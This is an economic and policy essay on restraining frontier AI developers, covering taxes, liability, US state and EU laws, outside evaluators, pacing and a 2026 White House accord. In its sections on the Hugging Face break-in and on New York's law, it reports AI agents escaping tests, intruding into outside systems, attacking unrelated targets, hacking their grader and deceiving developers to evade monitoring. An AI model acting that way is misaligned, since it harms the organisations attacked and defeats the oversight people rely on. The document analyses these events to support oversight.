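A Pigouvian tax must be based on something measurable. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) compares several possible tax bases, including computing, electricity, profits and tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. All are easier to observe than danger, but none tracks it closely.

Suppose two developers each train a model that could cause a disaster costing $100 billion. The careless one uses 100 units of computing. The careful one uses 10 more to test its model and fix the problems it finds, which lowers the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. A third company runs a popular homework helper that is too weak to be dangerous.

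| | Computing used | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Tax of $10 million a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless developer | 100 | 1% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Careful developer | 110 | 0.1% | $100 million | $1.1 billion |
| Homework helper | 300 | 0% | 0 | $3 billion |

A tax on computing can charge a careful developer more than a careless one, and a harmless company most of all. It also rewards anyone who reaches the same dangerous capability with less computing. That is a good result if the aim is to save electricity. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) is closer to that aim when it discusses taxing computing and tokens to penalise inefficiency.

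Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on the tokens companies sell falls on use and misses training, so a developer that kept a dangerous model for its own staff could avoid it. A tax on renting data centre time would reach training, but the largest developers could build their own data centres. An electricity tax would apply to both kinds of data centre, but the rate would be the same whether the power trained a model to predict protein structures or to hack banks.

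To address the risks of the largest models, Faivre and Cen consider taxing unusually high profits. Such a tax would take money from the companies that gain most, but Faivre and Cen accept that it would not distinguish good uses from bad, so it would give developers no reason to be careful. The government could reduce the tax for companies whose models do well on safety tests. That would reward care, as long as developers couldn't learn to pass the tests without making their models much safer.

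Taxes are also practical, because governments already know how to collect them and the US Congress can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. The revenue could pay for inspectors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, was due to receive up to $10 million in 2026, according to Faivre and Cen. A tax on AI companies seems better suited to funding oversight than to charging them for the risk of catastrophe.

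### What lowering the risk is worth

An estimate of the harm would at least show how much effort is justified. The Stanford economist Charles Jones made one for the most extreme case in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US policymakers value preventing a death at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of dying is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per head. If the danger is spread over the next two decades, that comes to about $5,000 per person a year. Jones concludes that spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much it reduces the risk.

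Jones compares this with the coronavirus pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. In most scenarios of his fuller model, it was worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, or roughly $300 billion for the United States, even when he gave no value to future generations.

These figures show what removing the risk would be worth, but nobody knows how much risk, if any, a given sum would remove. Even so, Jones's $300 billion could be a hundred times too high and current public spending, at $10 million for the evaluation centre, would still look inadequate. Companies also spend money on safety, but not enough to close the gap.

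A Pigouvian tax on this risk would be very hard to set, even using the same $10 million per life. About 340 million people live in the United States, so a training run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all of them does $340 billion of expected harm. A tax of that size would in effect ban the run. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the tax is $340 million, which a leading developer could pay. No available evidence can distinguish between these two probabilities. The problem resembles Weitzman's river, where harm jumps at a threshold and a limit is safer than a price, except that here nobody knows where the threshold is.

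### Slower adoption as a way to learn

When the size of a risk is unknown, a government can also slow a new technology's adoption to allow time to find out. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and Todd Lensman analysed this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology makes many industries more productive but may cause serious damage, and society learns more about the danger over time. The damage may be irreversible because an industry that has come to depend on the technology may be unable to stop using it.

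In a simplified example, the technology would earn each of three industries 10 in its first year and 90 in total over later years. There is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful, and after the first year everyone finds out whether it is. Industries that adopted it straight away can't go back, so if it is harmful they do all the damage in the first column. Industries that waited adopt it only if it proves safe, so they expect to earn 80 percent of 90, or 72.

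| | Damage if harmful | Society's expected gain from adopting now | Society's expected gain from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film editing | 50 | 90 | 72 |
| Banking | 130 | 74 | 72 |
| Power grids | 600 | −20 | 72 |
| All three | | 144 | 216 |

Film editors and banks should adopt the technology now and power grids should wait, which gives society 236. But a firm that ignores the damage compares 100 from adopting now with 72 from adopting later, so all three industries adopt immediately and society gets only 144. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that adoption is inefficient when firms do not bear all the damage, and that the best path is gradual adoption that speeds up over time.

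A one-year pause for everyone would give society 216, which is much better than no rule but worse than a rule that holds back only the power grids. Acemoglu and Lensman find more generally that treating every industry alike helps but usually isn't enough.

They also find that faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Suppose faster progress doubles both the later gains and the damage, while the first year still earns 10. Banks would then gain 138 for society by adopting at once and 144 by waiting, so they should wait too, because mistakes do more damage while the first year is worth no more than before.

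The case for waiting depends on how people learn about a danger. If they learn only by using the technology, they will learn little from a general pause, and a small trial in an industry where failures would do limited damage is better. Waiting also suits some AI risks better than others. A regulator could keep AI agents away from power grids until someone has tested them. But a model that evades its developer's control during testing may do harm before any industry adopts it, so any pause would have to apply to training or to use inside the company.

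### What the law now requires

American states and the European Union have started with rules on disclosure and risk management. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, although the European Commission could not fine their developers until August 2026. The table shows what the laws require of the largest developers.

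| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Strictest duties presumed to apply above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and report on new models | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report on new models | Test models, reduce serious risks and keep models secure |
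| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

FRB Law's guide *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* lists California's thresholds and penalties, and Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) lists New York's penalties. New York's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state counts the computing used both to train a model and to refine it, which closes one loophole. But any fixed threshold misses a dangerous model trained with slightly less computing, and Faivre and Cen warn that such cutoffs encourage companies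 to restructure to avoid them.

New York's rules cover more of what happens inside AI companies than a tax on sales would. Developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also report any model that, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Both requirements apply even if no one has been hurt. The state charges large developers the cost of running the office that receives these reports, and the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

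However, the developers write their own frameworks, and New York mainly holds them to what they wrote. FRB Law describes an earlier version of the Act that barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Before that version took effect, the legislature replaced it with one that has no such ban. This looks like the weakening that Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, though they would also ask for evidence that the industry caused the change and that it harmed the public.

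The EU comes closer to the kind of rule Friedman's view relies on. A developer whose model could cause large-scale harm must by law assess and reduce that risk, whatever it has committed to in its own framework. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It has had the power to fine for only a few months, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use that power.

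### Penalties beside the harm

A model with a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm has an expected cost to society of $1 billion. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, a thousandth of that. New York could collect $1 billion only if the developer committed 334 violations and paid the maximum for each. Under the EU Act, a fine of 3 percent of revenue reaches $1 billion for a developer with about $33 billion in annual revenue, so the largest companies could face a fine as big as the expected harm.

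The comparison is a little unfair to the states, because they fine a company for breaking a duty, not for causing a disaster. The threat of a $1 million fine is probably enough to make a large company publish a safety framework, because publishing costs it very little. The same fine would do much less to enforce an expensive duty. Suppose a developer's framework says it must hold back a model until it has fixed a weakness, and each month of delay costs it $200 million. A $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision. The embarrassment of being caught may matter more, though the fine at least makes a broken promise a public legal matter.

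A developer that follows these rules also doesn't pay for the risk that remains. It could comply perfectly, release a model with a 1 percent chance of disaster, and owe nothing under the Acts unless the disaster revealed a breach. A tax or a court would have to make it pay for that remaining risk.

European courts will soon have a new basis for making AI producers pay for harm. A new EU directive on defective products will apply, through national laws, to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems. Liability is strict, so victims need to show only that the product was defective and caused their injury. If the technology is too complex for a victim to prove this, and a defect or a causal link seems likely, the court can presume that defect or link. Unlike the previous directive, the new one does not let countries cap a producer's total liability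 for deaths and injuries from identical products.

These rules suit ordinary accidents better than catastrophes. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, excluding property and data used purely for work. If a cyberattack shut down a thousand factories, their owners could not recover the lost output under these rules. A court would also have to decide whether a model that helped a criminal was defective, which depends on how much safety the public was entitled to expect. In most cases a company can defend itself by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence may be quite strong for a model whose abilities surprise its own developers.

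The directive also does nothing about companies whose assets are worth less than the harm they cause. The proposals for developers to insure each other or pay fees in advance are meant to address this, but they also require someone to estimate the risk.

New York's RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue, although it does not change their rights under other laws. A developer can still argue that someone else was responsible, such as the person who used its model to build a weapon.

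### What outsiders cannot see

Every external check on a developer depends on knowing what happens inside it. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, got a closer look inside a developer than any outsider had before. A small team spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The team examined internal figures on computing, staffing and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

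The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to help from AI. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. If the speed has roughly doubled, then as much progress now happens in the year a legislature takes to act as used to happen in two.

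The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have. If the danger comes partly from speed, publishing ways to go faster would harm outsiders. But it means that developers have the best excuse to withhold the facts a regulator most needs.

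Anthropic had already reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its pace substantially, but by less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's private version put the central estimate at just under a doubling and said a larger speed-up seemed plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was literally true but more reassuring than the private figures.

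METR separately reviewed that August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Someone reading only the public report could not have made that second judgement with any confidence.

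Released models are also a poor guide, because companies keep stronger ones to themselves. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models rule out that interpretation. He wants Congress to see the full evidence and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it.

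Anthropic deserves some credit for voluntarily giving METR access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. The developers that signed a White House accord in September 2026 have pledged to use outside evaluators or auditors. However, a company that grants access voluntarily also chooses who gets it and can withdraw it later. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism, as does an official who hopes for a job in the industry.

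The RAISE Act would not have produced METR's findings. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Developers also write the confidential summaries that the state receives. A proposed second version of the Act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing power that companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). These audits would matter more than larger fines if the main problem is that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken its promises.

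Courts have stronger powers to demand documents, but usually only once somebody has sued. DuPont's internal papers on PFOA came out through lawsuits, decades after the company had made its decisions. Evidence that arrives so late can still help if courts are able to remedy the harm, but it is of much less use after a pandemic.

### Firms that know most and gain most from speed

A developer already has all the information METR saw, and more. It can delay a model the day it finds a problem, without waiting for a legislature or a lawsuit. Arrow wanted firms to accept an obligation when they know far more about a product's safety than anyone else, and frontier AI seems to fit that condition as well as any product.

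A developer can have a financial incentive to skip testing that would benefit society. Suppose three more months of testing would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent and cost the developer $300 million in lost sales. Testing would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so it is worth the cost to society. But a developer with assets of $20 billion can lose no more than that in court. Testing would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $100 million, less than the lost sales, so it releases the model now.

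Owners who care about strangers might decide differently. Testing would leave them $200 million worse off after counting the damages they avoid, and spare other people $400 million in harm. In Hart and Zingales's first model, they would vote to wait for testing if they counted harm to others at least half as much as their own money. But shareholders can only vote on what they know about, and they read the same redacted reports as the public.

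Waiting also sets a developer back further if AI is helping to build the next model, because a company that withholds its best model from its own researchers during testing delays its later models too. METR's findings suggest that this setback has grown, and they are also a reason to think that testing has become more urgent.

A developer's lead over its rivals limits what its restraint can achieve. If the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader can delay a new ability by three months and the world gets it three months later. If the leader waits nine months, the rival gets there after six, so the last three months add no delay and could do harm if the rival tests less. The same leakage weakens one firm's promise to stop making a dirty product, but it is worse with AI because a rival's model can do whatever the leader's could have done. Safety work that other developers copy is an exception,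 because it helps even after the leader has lost its lead.

### Which conditions fail

All four views depend on knowing roughly how large the risk is, and nobody knows this for catastrophic AI harms. A legislature needs the figure to set a tax or to judge whether a rule is worth its cost. A developer needs it to decide how long to wait. Courts can normally manage without it because they assess harm after it happens, but not when the harm would exceed everything the company owns. People who expect governments to make matters worse also need it, since they argue that intervention would do more harm than the risk itself. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 10 million for each model, a clumsy regulator may well do more harm than good. At 1 in 10,000, using Jones's value for a life, even a wasteful regulator could be worth its cost.

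Other conditions fail for some views and not for others:

| Condition | Who relies on it | Does it hold for severe AI harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The company can pay for the harm | Courts | For many cyberattacks, but not for a pandemic or worse |
| Victims can trace the harm to a model | Courts | Sometimes, though a criminal often stands in between |
| Those at risk can bargain with the developer | Private bargaining | No, because they may number billions |
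| Lawmakers can keep up | Governments | Doubtful if progress has doubled in speed |
| The regulator is independent of the industry | Governments | Partly, but it depends on developers for information |
| Somebody can see inside the company | Governments and courts | Rarely, and mostly when the company agrees |
| Caution does not cost the company its position | Firms | Not while rivals are close behind |
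| Whoever acts can reach every developer | Governments, courts and firms | No, as long as developers work in several countries |

Liability fits cyberattacks best. They are common enough to produce a record, many victims are businesses that can afford lawyers, and a large developer could pay for a lot of damage. Liability could address much of the harm if courts accepted claims for business losses, which the new EU directive does not cover. A rule is better suited to models that help with biological weapons, because the harm could be too large for a developer to pay for, and a regulator can at least test whether a model gives that help before its release. Loss of control is the hardest risk for every view. It may begin inside a company, where outsiders cannot see it, and there are no past accidents from which to estimate its likelihood.

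The reports that New York will start collecting in January 2027 could supply some of the missing evidence, especially if developers record their near misses honestly. The state must publish its first summary in 2028, with the incidents anonymised and combined.

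## The 2026 dispute over who should restrain AI developers

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models if their abilities got ahead of its safety measures, whether or not other developers stopped too. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. A reasonable argument for this is that a developer that pauses while close rivals carry on delays a dangerous ability only until they catch up. But such a promise matters only when it is hard to keep. Critics were still faulting Anthropic for the decision in November.

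By June, Anthropic was discussing a pause that developers would take together. Its Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) noted that the essay closed with a call for a slowdown, and warned that antitrust law might prevent developers from agreeing on one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubted that legislatures could keep up with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared their slowness to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

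### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But he was worried because the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that graded their work.

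Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's staff had raised security concerns months before the break-in and that executives had ignored them. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing. At DuPont, too, the business side overruled the people who understood the danger. Arrow was right that a firm often knows more about its product than outsiders do, but the employees with that knowledge may not make the decisions.

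A group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in, alleging that the company had violated a California computer fraud law. They argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the agents acted autonomously.

Even if they win, ordinary damages would cover only the harm that occurred. Suppose the break-in did $1 million of damage and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm was about $101 million, and the company would pay about 1 percent of it. Gabriel Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses is meant for cases like this.

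Also in July, AI company staff published a statement on pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in model capability so that safety work can keep up. On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models. Smaller AI companies were unhappy that the government was keeping its rulebook private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). There may be security reasons for the secrecy, but anyone who shares Stigler's suspicions would worry about rules that the largest companies help to shape and their smaller competitors cannot read.

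### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted developers to keep training models but to take enough time to make each one safe, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

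| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get ongoing access like an employee's, check safety commitments and report incidents | Each company, and governments to make the others follow |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government support |
| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance | The United States and other democratic governments |

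Anthropic bound itself only to the first step, embedded evaluators. Without them, outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept a promise to slow down, but the evaluators do not themselves slow it down. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, who have legal authority, Anthropic's evaluators are there because the company invited them.

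He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act in the world coherently enough to be worth studying. Slowing down at that point, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety research. His case for waiting depends on what people learn in the meantime, as it does in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

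The essay combines two of the four views on who should correct harm. Anthropic would act first where no law required it, and governments would then bind the companies that did not follow. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all agreed with the essay within hours.

### Whether pacing protects the leader

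Trent, a blogger, thought slowing frontier development would protect the companies already there from competition. Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but asked who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two quarters running and was preparing to go public. He concluded that people should take Amodei's warnings just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

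Former Federal Communications Commission chairman Tom Wheeler, law professor Zephyr Teachout and cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also criticized self-regulation. Their criticism only partly applies to Amodei's essay, because he asked governments to regulate Anthropic as well as its competitors.

Amodei had proposed letting the federal government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. A public choice economist would find that request suspicious in itself. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, treats the proposal as a restriction on open-source models, which anyone can download and run. It compares the request to makers of new medicines designing an approval process so expensive that nobody could sell cheap copies. The comparison has some force, because a test that costs every developer the same amount is a small expense for Anthropic and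 may be too much for a new company.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A firm's support for a rule that costs it nothing is poor evidence of restraint, as Hewlett-Packard's support for stricter environmental controls showed.

Whether a limit would favour the leader depends on what would happen without one. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If its rival would otherwise catch up, a limit that holds both companies to the same pace protects the lead. But suppose the leader's models let it work twice as fast while the rival continues at the old pace. After a year without a limit, the leader is 18 months ahead. With a limit that holds both to the old pace, it is still only six months ahead.

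METR estimates that Anthropic has been moving about twice as fast as before, although its rivals may have sped up as well. Limiting the pace of development could therefore be expensive for Anthropic, even though the company asked for it. The critics' argument is stronger against costly approval tests than against a limit on using AI to speed up research.

### Leaving it to liability

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, thought that companies that wanted to slow down could do so voluntarily. He opposed an antitrust waiver and wanted product liability to discipline developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed shielding developers from liability.

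This is close to the view that courts should be the main restraint on developers. The two positions also fit together, because a developer shielded from liability would have little reason to be careful under Sacks's approach. Even people who want regulation have reason to oppose a shield, since Shavell found that rules usually work best alongside the threat of damages.

Liability works better for the break-in at Hugging Face than for the botnet Amodei fears. Most developers could not pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a court would rule only after the damage was done. The law is also unsettled. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from chatbots, Duball reports. A company that cannot predict what it will owe may take too much care or too little.

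Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the harm would take regulation as well as liability, and a change to the race that drives developers to make unsafe decisions.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily leaves each developer to bear the cost alone. Suppose four developers each earn 100 a quarter. If one delays its new model by a quarter, it loses 30 as customers move to its rivals. If all four delay, customers have no better model to switch to, and each developer loses only 5. An agreement therefore makes restraint much cheaper, and a developer that cares somewhat about safety might accept a loss of 5 but refuse a loss of 30.

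Under the agreement, customers get an older model for the same subscription price. The four companies might also like the agreement because it lets them spend less on computing. A customer's lawyer would see the agreement as competitors agreeing to hold back their product.

US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal per se, which means the companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their effects on competition, but even then a safety argument may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerously cheap work. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

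Other kinds of cooperation, such as joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources, are easier to defend. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from such work even when it is clearly beneficial. An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could reassure companies without new legislation by issuing guidance that the agencies will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

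Guidance of this kind would not stop private lawsuits. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Courts usually want more evidence of an agreement than similar public statements by competitors. Still, the risk of such a lawsuit might lead a company's lawyers to tell its chief executive to keep quiet about pacing.

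Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. Supporters of an exemption also tried to add it to the defence bill. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the companies' request a ruse and proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington offers real leadership.

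Altman is probably right about testing and sharing information on incidents, since neither requires anyone to sell a worse product, but Amodei is probably right about limits on speed, which come much closer to what antitrust law forbids. An antitrust exemption would have to distinguish between these kinds of cooperation, and officials would have to watch the talks to make sure the companies discussed safety and not prices. Congress could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. This argument for legislation doesn't depend on trusting the developers.

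### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips most developers use.

The accord is the same document as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) uses that title for a document with the same date, signatories and terms that Mascellino gives for the accord. Amodei and the White House's critics at the Center for AI Safety call it the accord, while others, including the Cato Institute, call it the Joint Commitment.

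The companies agreed to four layers of controls:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and how well they follow their developers' intentions, during training and after release. It looks in particular at cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside checks the same thing.
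- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

They also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time".

The accord has no legal force of its own. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump, who called it "morally binding", announced no way to enforce it. A company that falsely told customers or investors it had passed an audit could still be sued for deceiving them, but nobody could sue it just for ignoring the accord. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse. Duball notes that he left out the FTC, the agency that usually pursues companies for misleading consumers.

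*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks, who did not sign the accord, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership, while Amodei, who did sign, stressed that it was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it a start. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. If he is right, an outside auditor may not be able to do much without the deep access that Amodei wanted evaluators to have.

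The accord's fourth layer could help with the failure that the New York Times described at OpenAI, because a safety team that executives ignored could take its warning to directors who do not run the company. But the directors still answer to the owners, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may go. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the Cato Institute, which generally favours less regulation, Londono (2026) called the framework in many ways a positive step that left other questions unanswered.

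A company could leave the accord with few consequences, which was also the weakness of the banks' climate alliance. The signatories have a stronger reason to stay than the banks did, because they all have dealings with the president who asked for the accord, but a president can lose interest or leave office.

Bebchuk and Tallarita worry that corporate promises delay legislation, but this concern is less serious here because no federal law was close to passing. Trump opposes one, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report. The accord could do more damage if Congress used it as an excuse to override state laws such as New York's, which Congress has already considered doing.

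Outside government, a campaign called Team Human began asking for an international agreement to slow AI down, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cited the February decision to drop the pause commitments. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so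 they presumably disagreed about what Anthropic should do instead.

On 30 November Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Without a law in place, Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. It now said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It would also delay pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, notes that 14 days is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

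Suppose the next model would take 180 days to develop at the current pace, and a newly built model speeds up that work once researchers are allowed to use it. Until then, they continue at the current pace.

| Wait before using the new model | Days to build the next one if the new model doubles the pace | Days if it makes the work ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 18 |
| 14 days | 97 | 31 |
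| 60 days | 120 | 72 |
| 90 days | 135 | 99 |

If the pace doubles, Anthropic's own wait lengthens three months of work by only a week. A 90-day wait would lengthen it by 45 days. The longer waits matter most if AI becomes extremely good at research, because they stop a company from producing several generations of models within weeks, before anyone can test the first. For now, the six-week delay in pretraining is the more burdensome step.

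The gap between 14 days and 90 is consistent with a company willing to give up some of its lead but not most of it. It also supports Amodei's case for a law, since a rule binding every developer would let Anthropic wait longer without falling behind. Critics can reply that the company has asked for a strict rule while following a loose one. Its share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the new limits to cost it much. Share prices move for many reasons, though, and Anthropic's had fallen below the offer price the week before.

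Amodei uses the term "Race to the Top" in his answer to people who say a safe company would not be in the race at all. Anthropic adopts a good practice, and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, this is leakage in reverse, because restraint at one firm also reduces harm from its rivals.

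He admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. His argument therefore differs from the November statement on whether the good practices that rivals copy reduce the risk by more than Anthropic's extra speed increases it. His evidence is mostly his own experience of recruitment. The White House accord, which also requires outside checks, came 17 days after he proposed embedded evaluators. This is some sign of influence, but the break-in at Hugging Face had already put pressure on everyone.

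He still rejects a full stop because he thinks it is infeasible, that it would let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first, and that people can build such AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but after February, nobody outside the company has a way to hold it to that.

### Talks between governments

Amodei's third step depends on the United States and China, and the two governments have begun to talk. After a summit in September, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Trump met Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this, according to Voice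 of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

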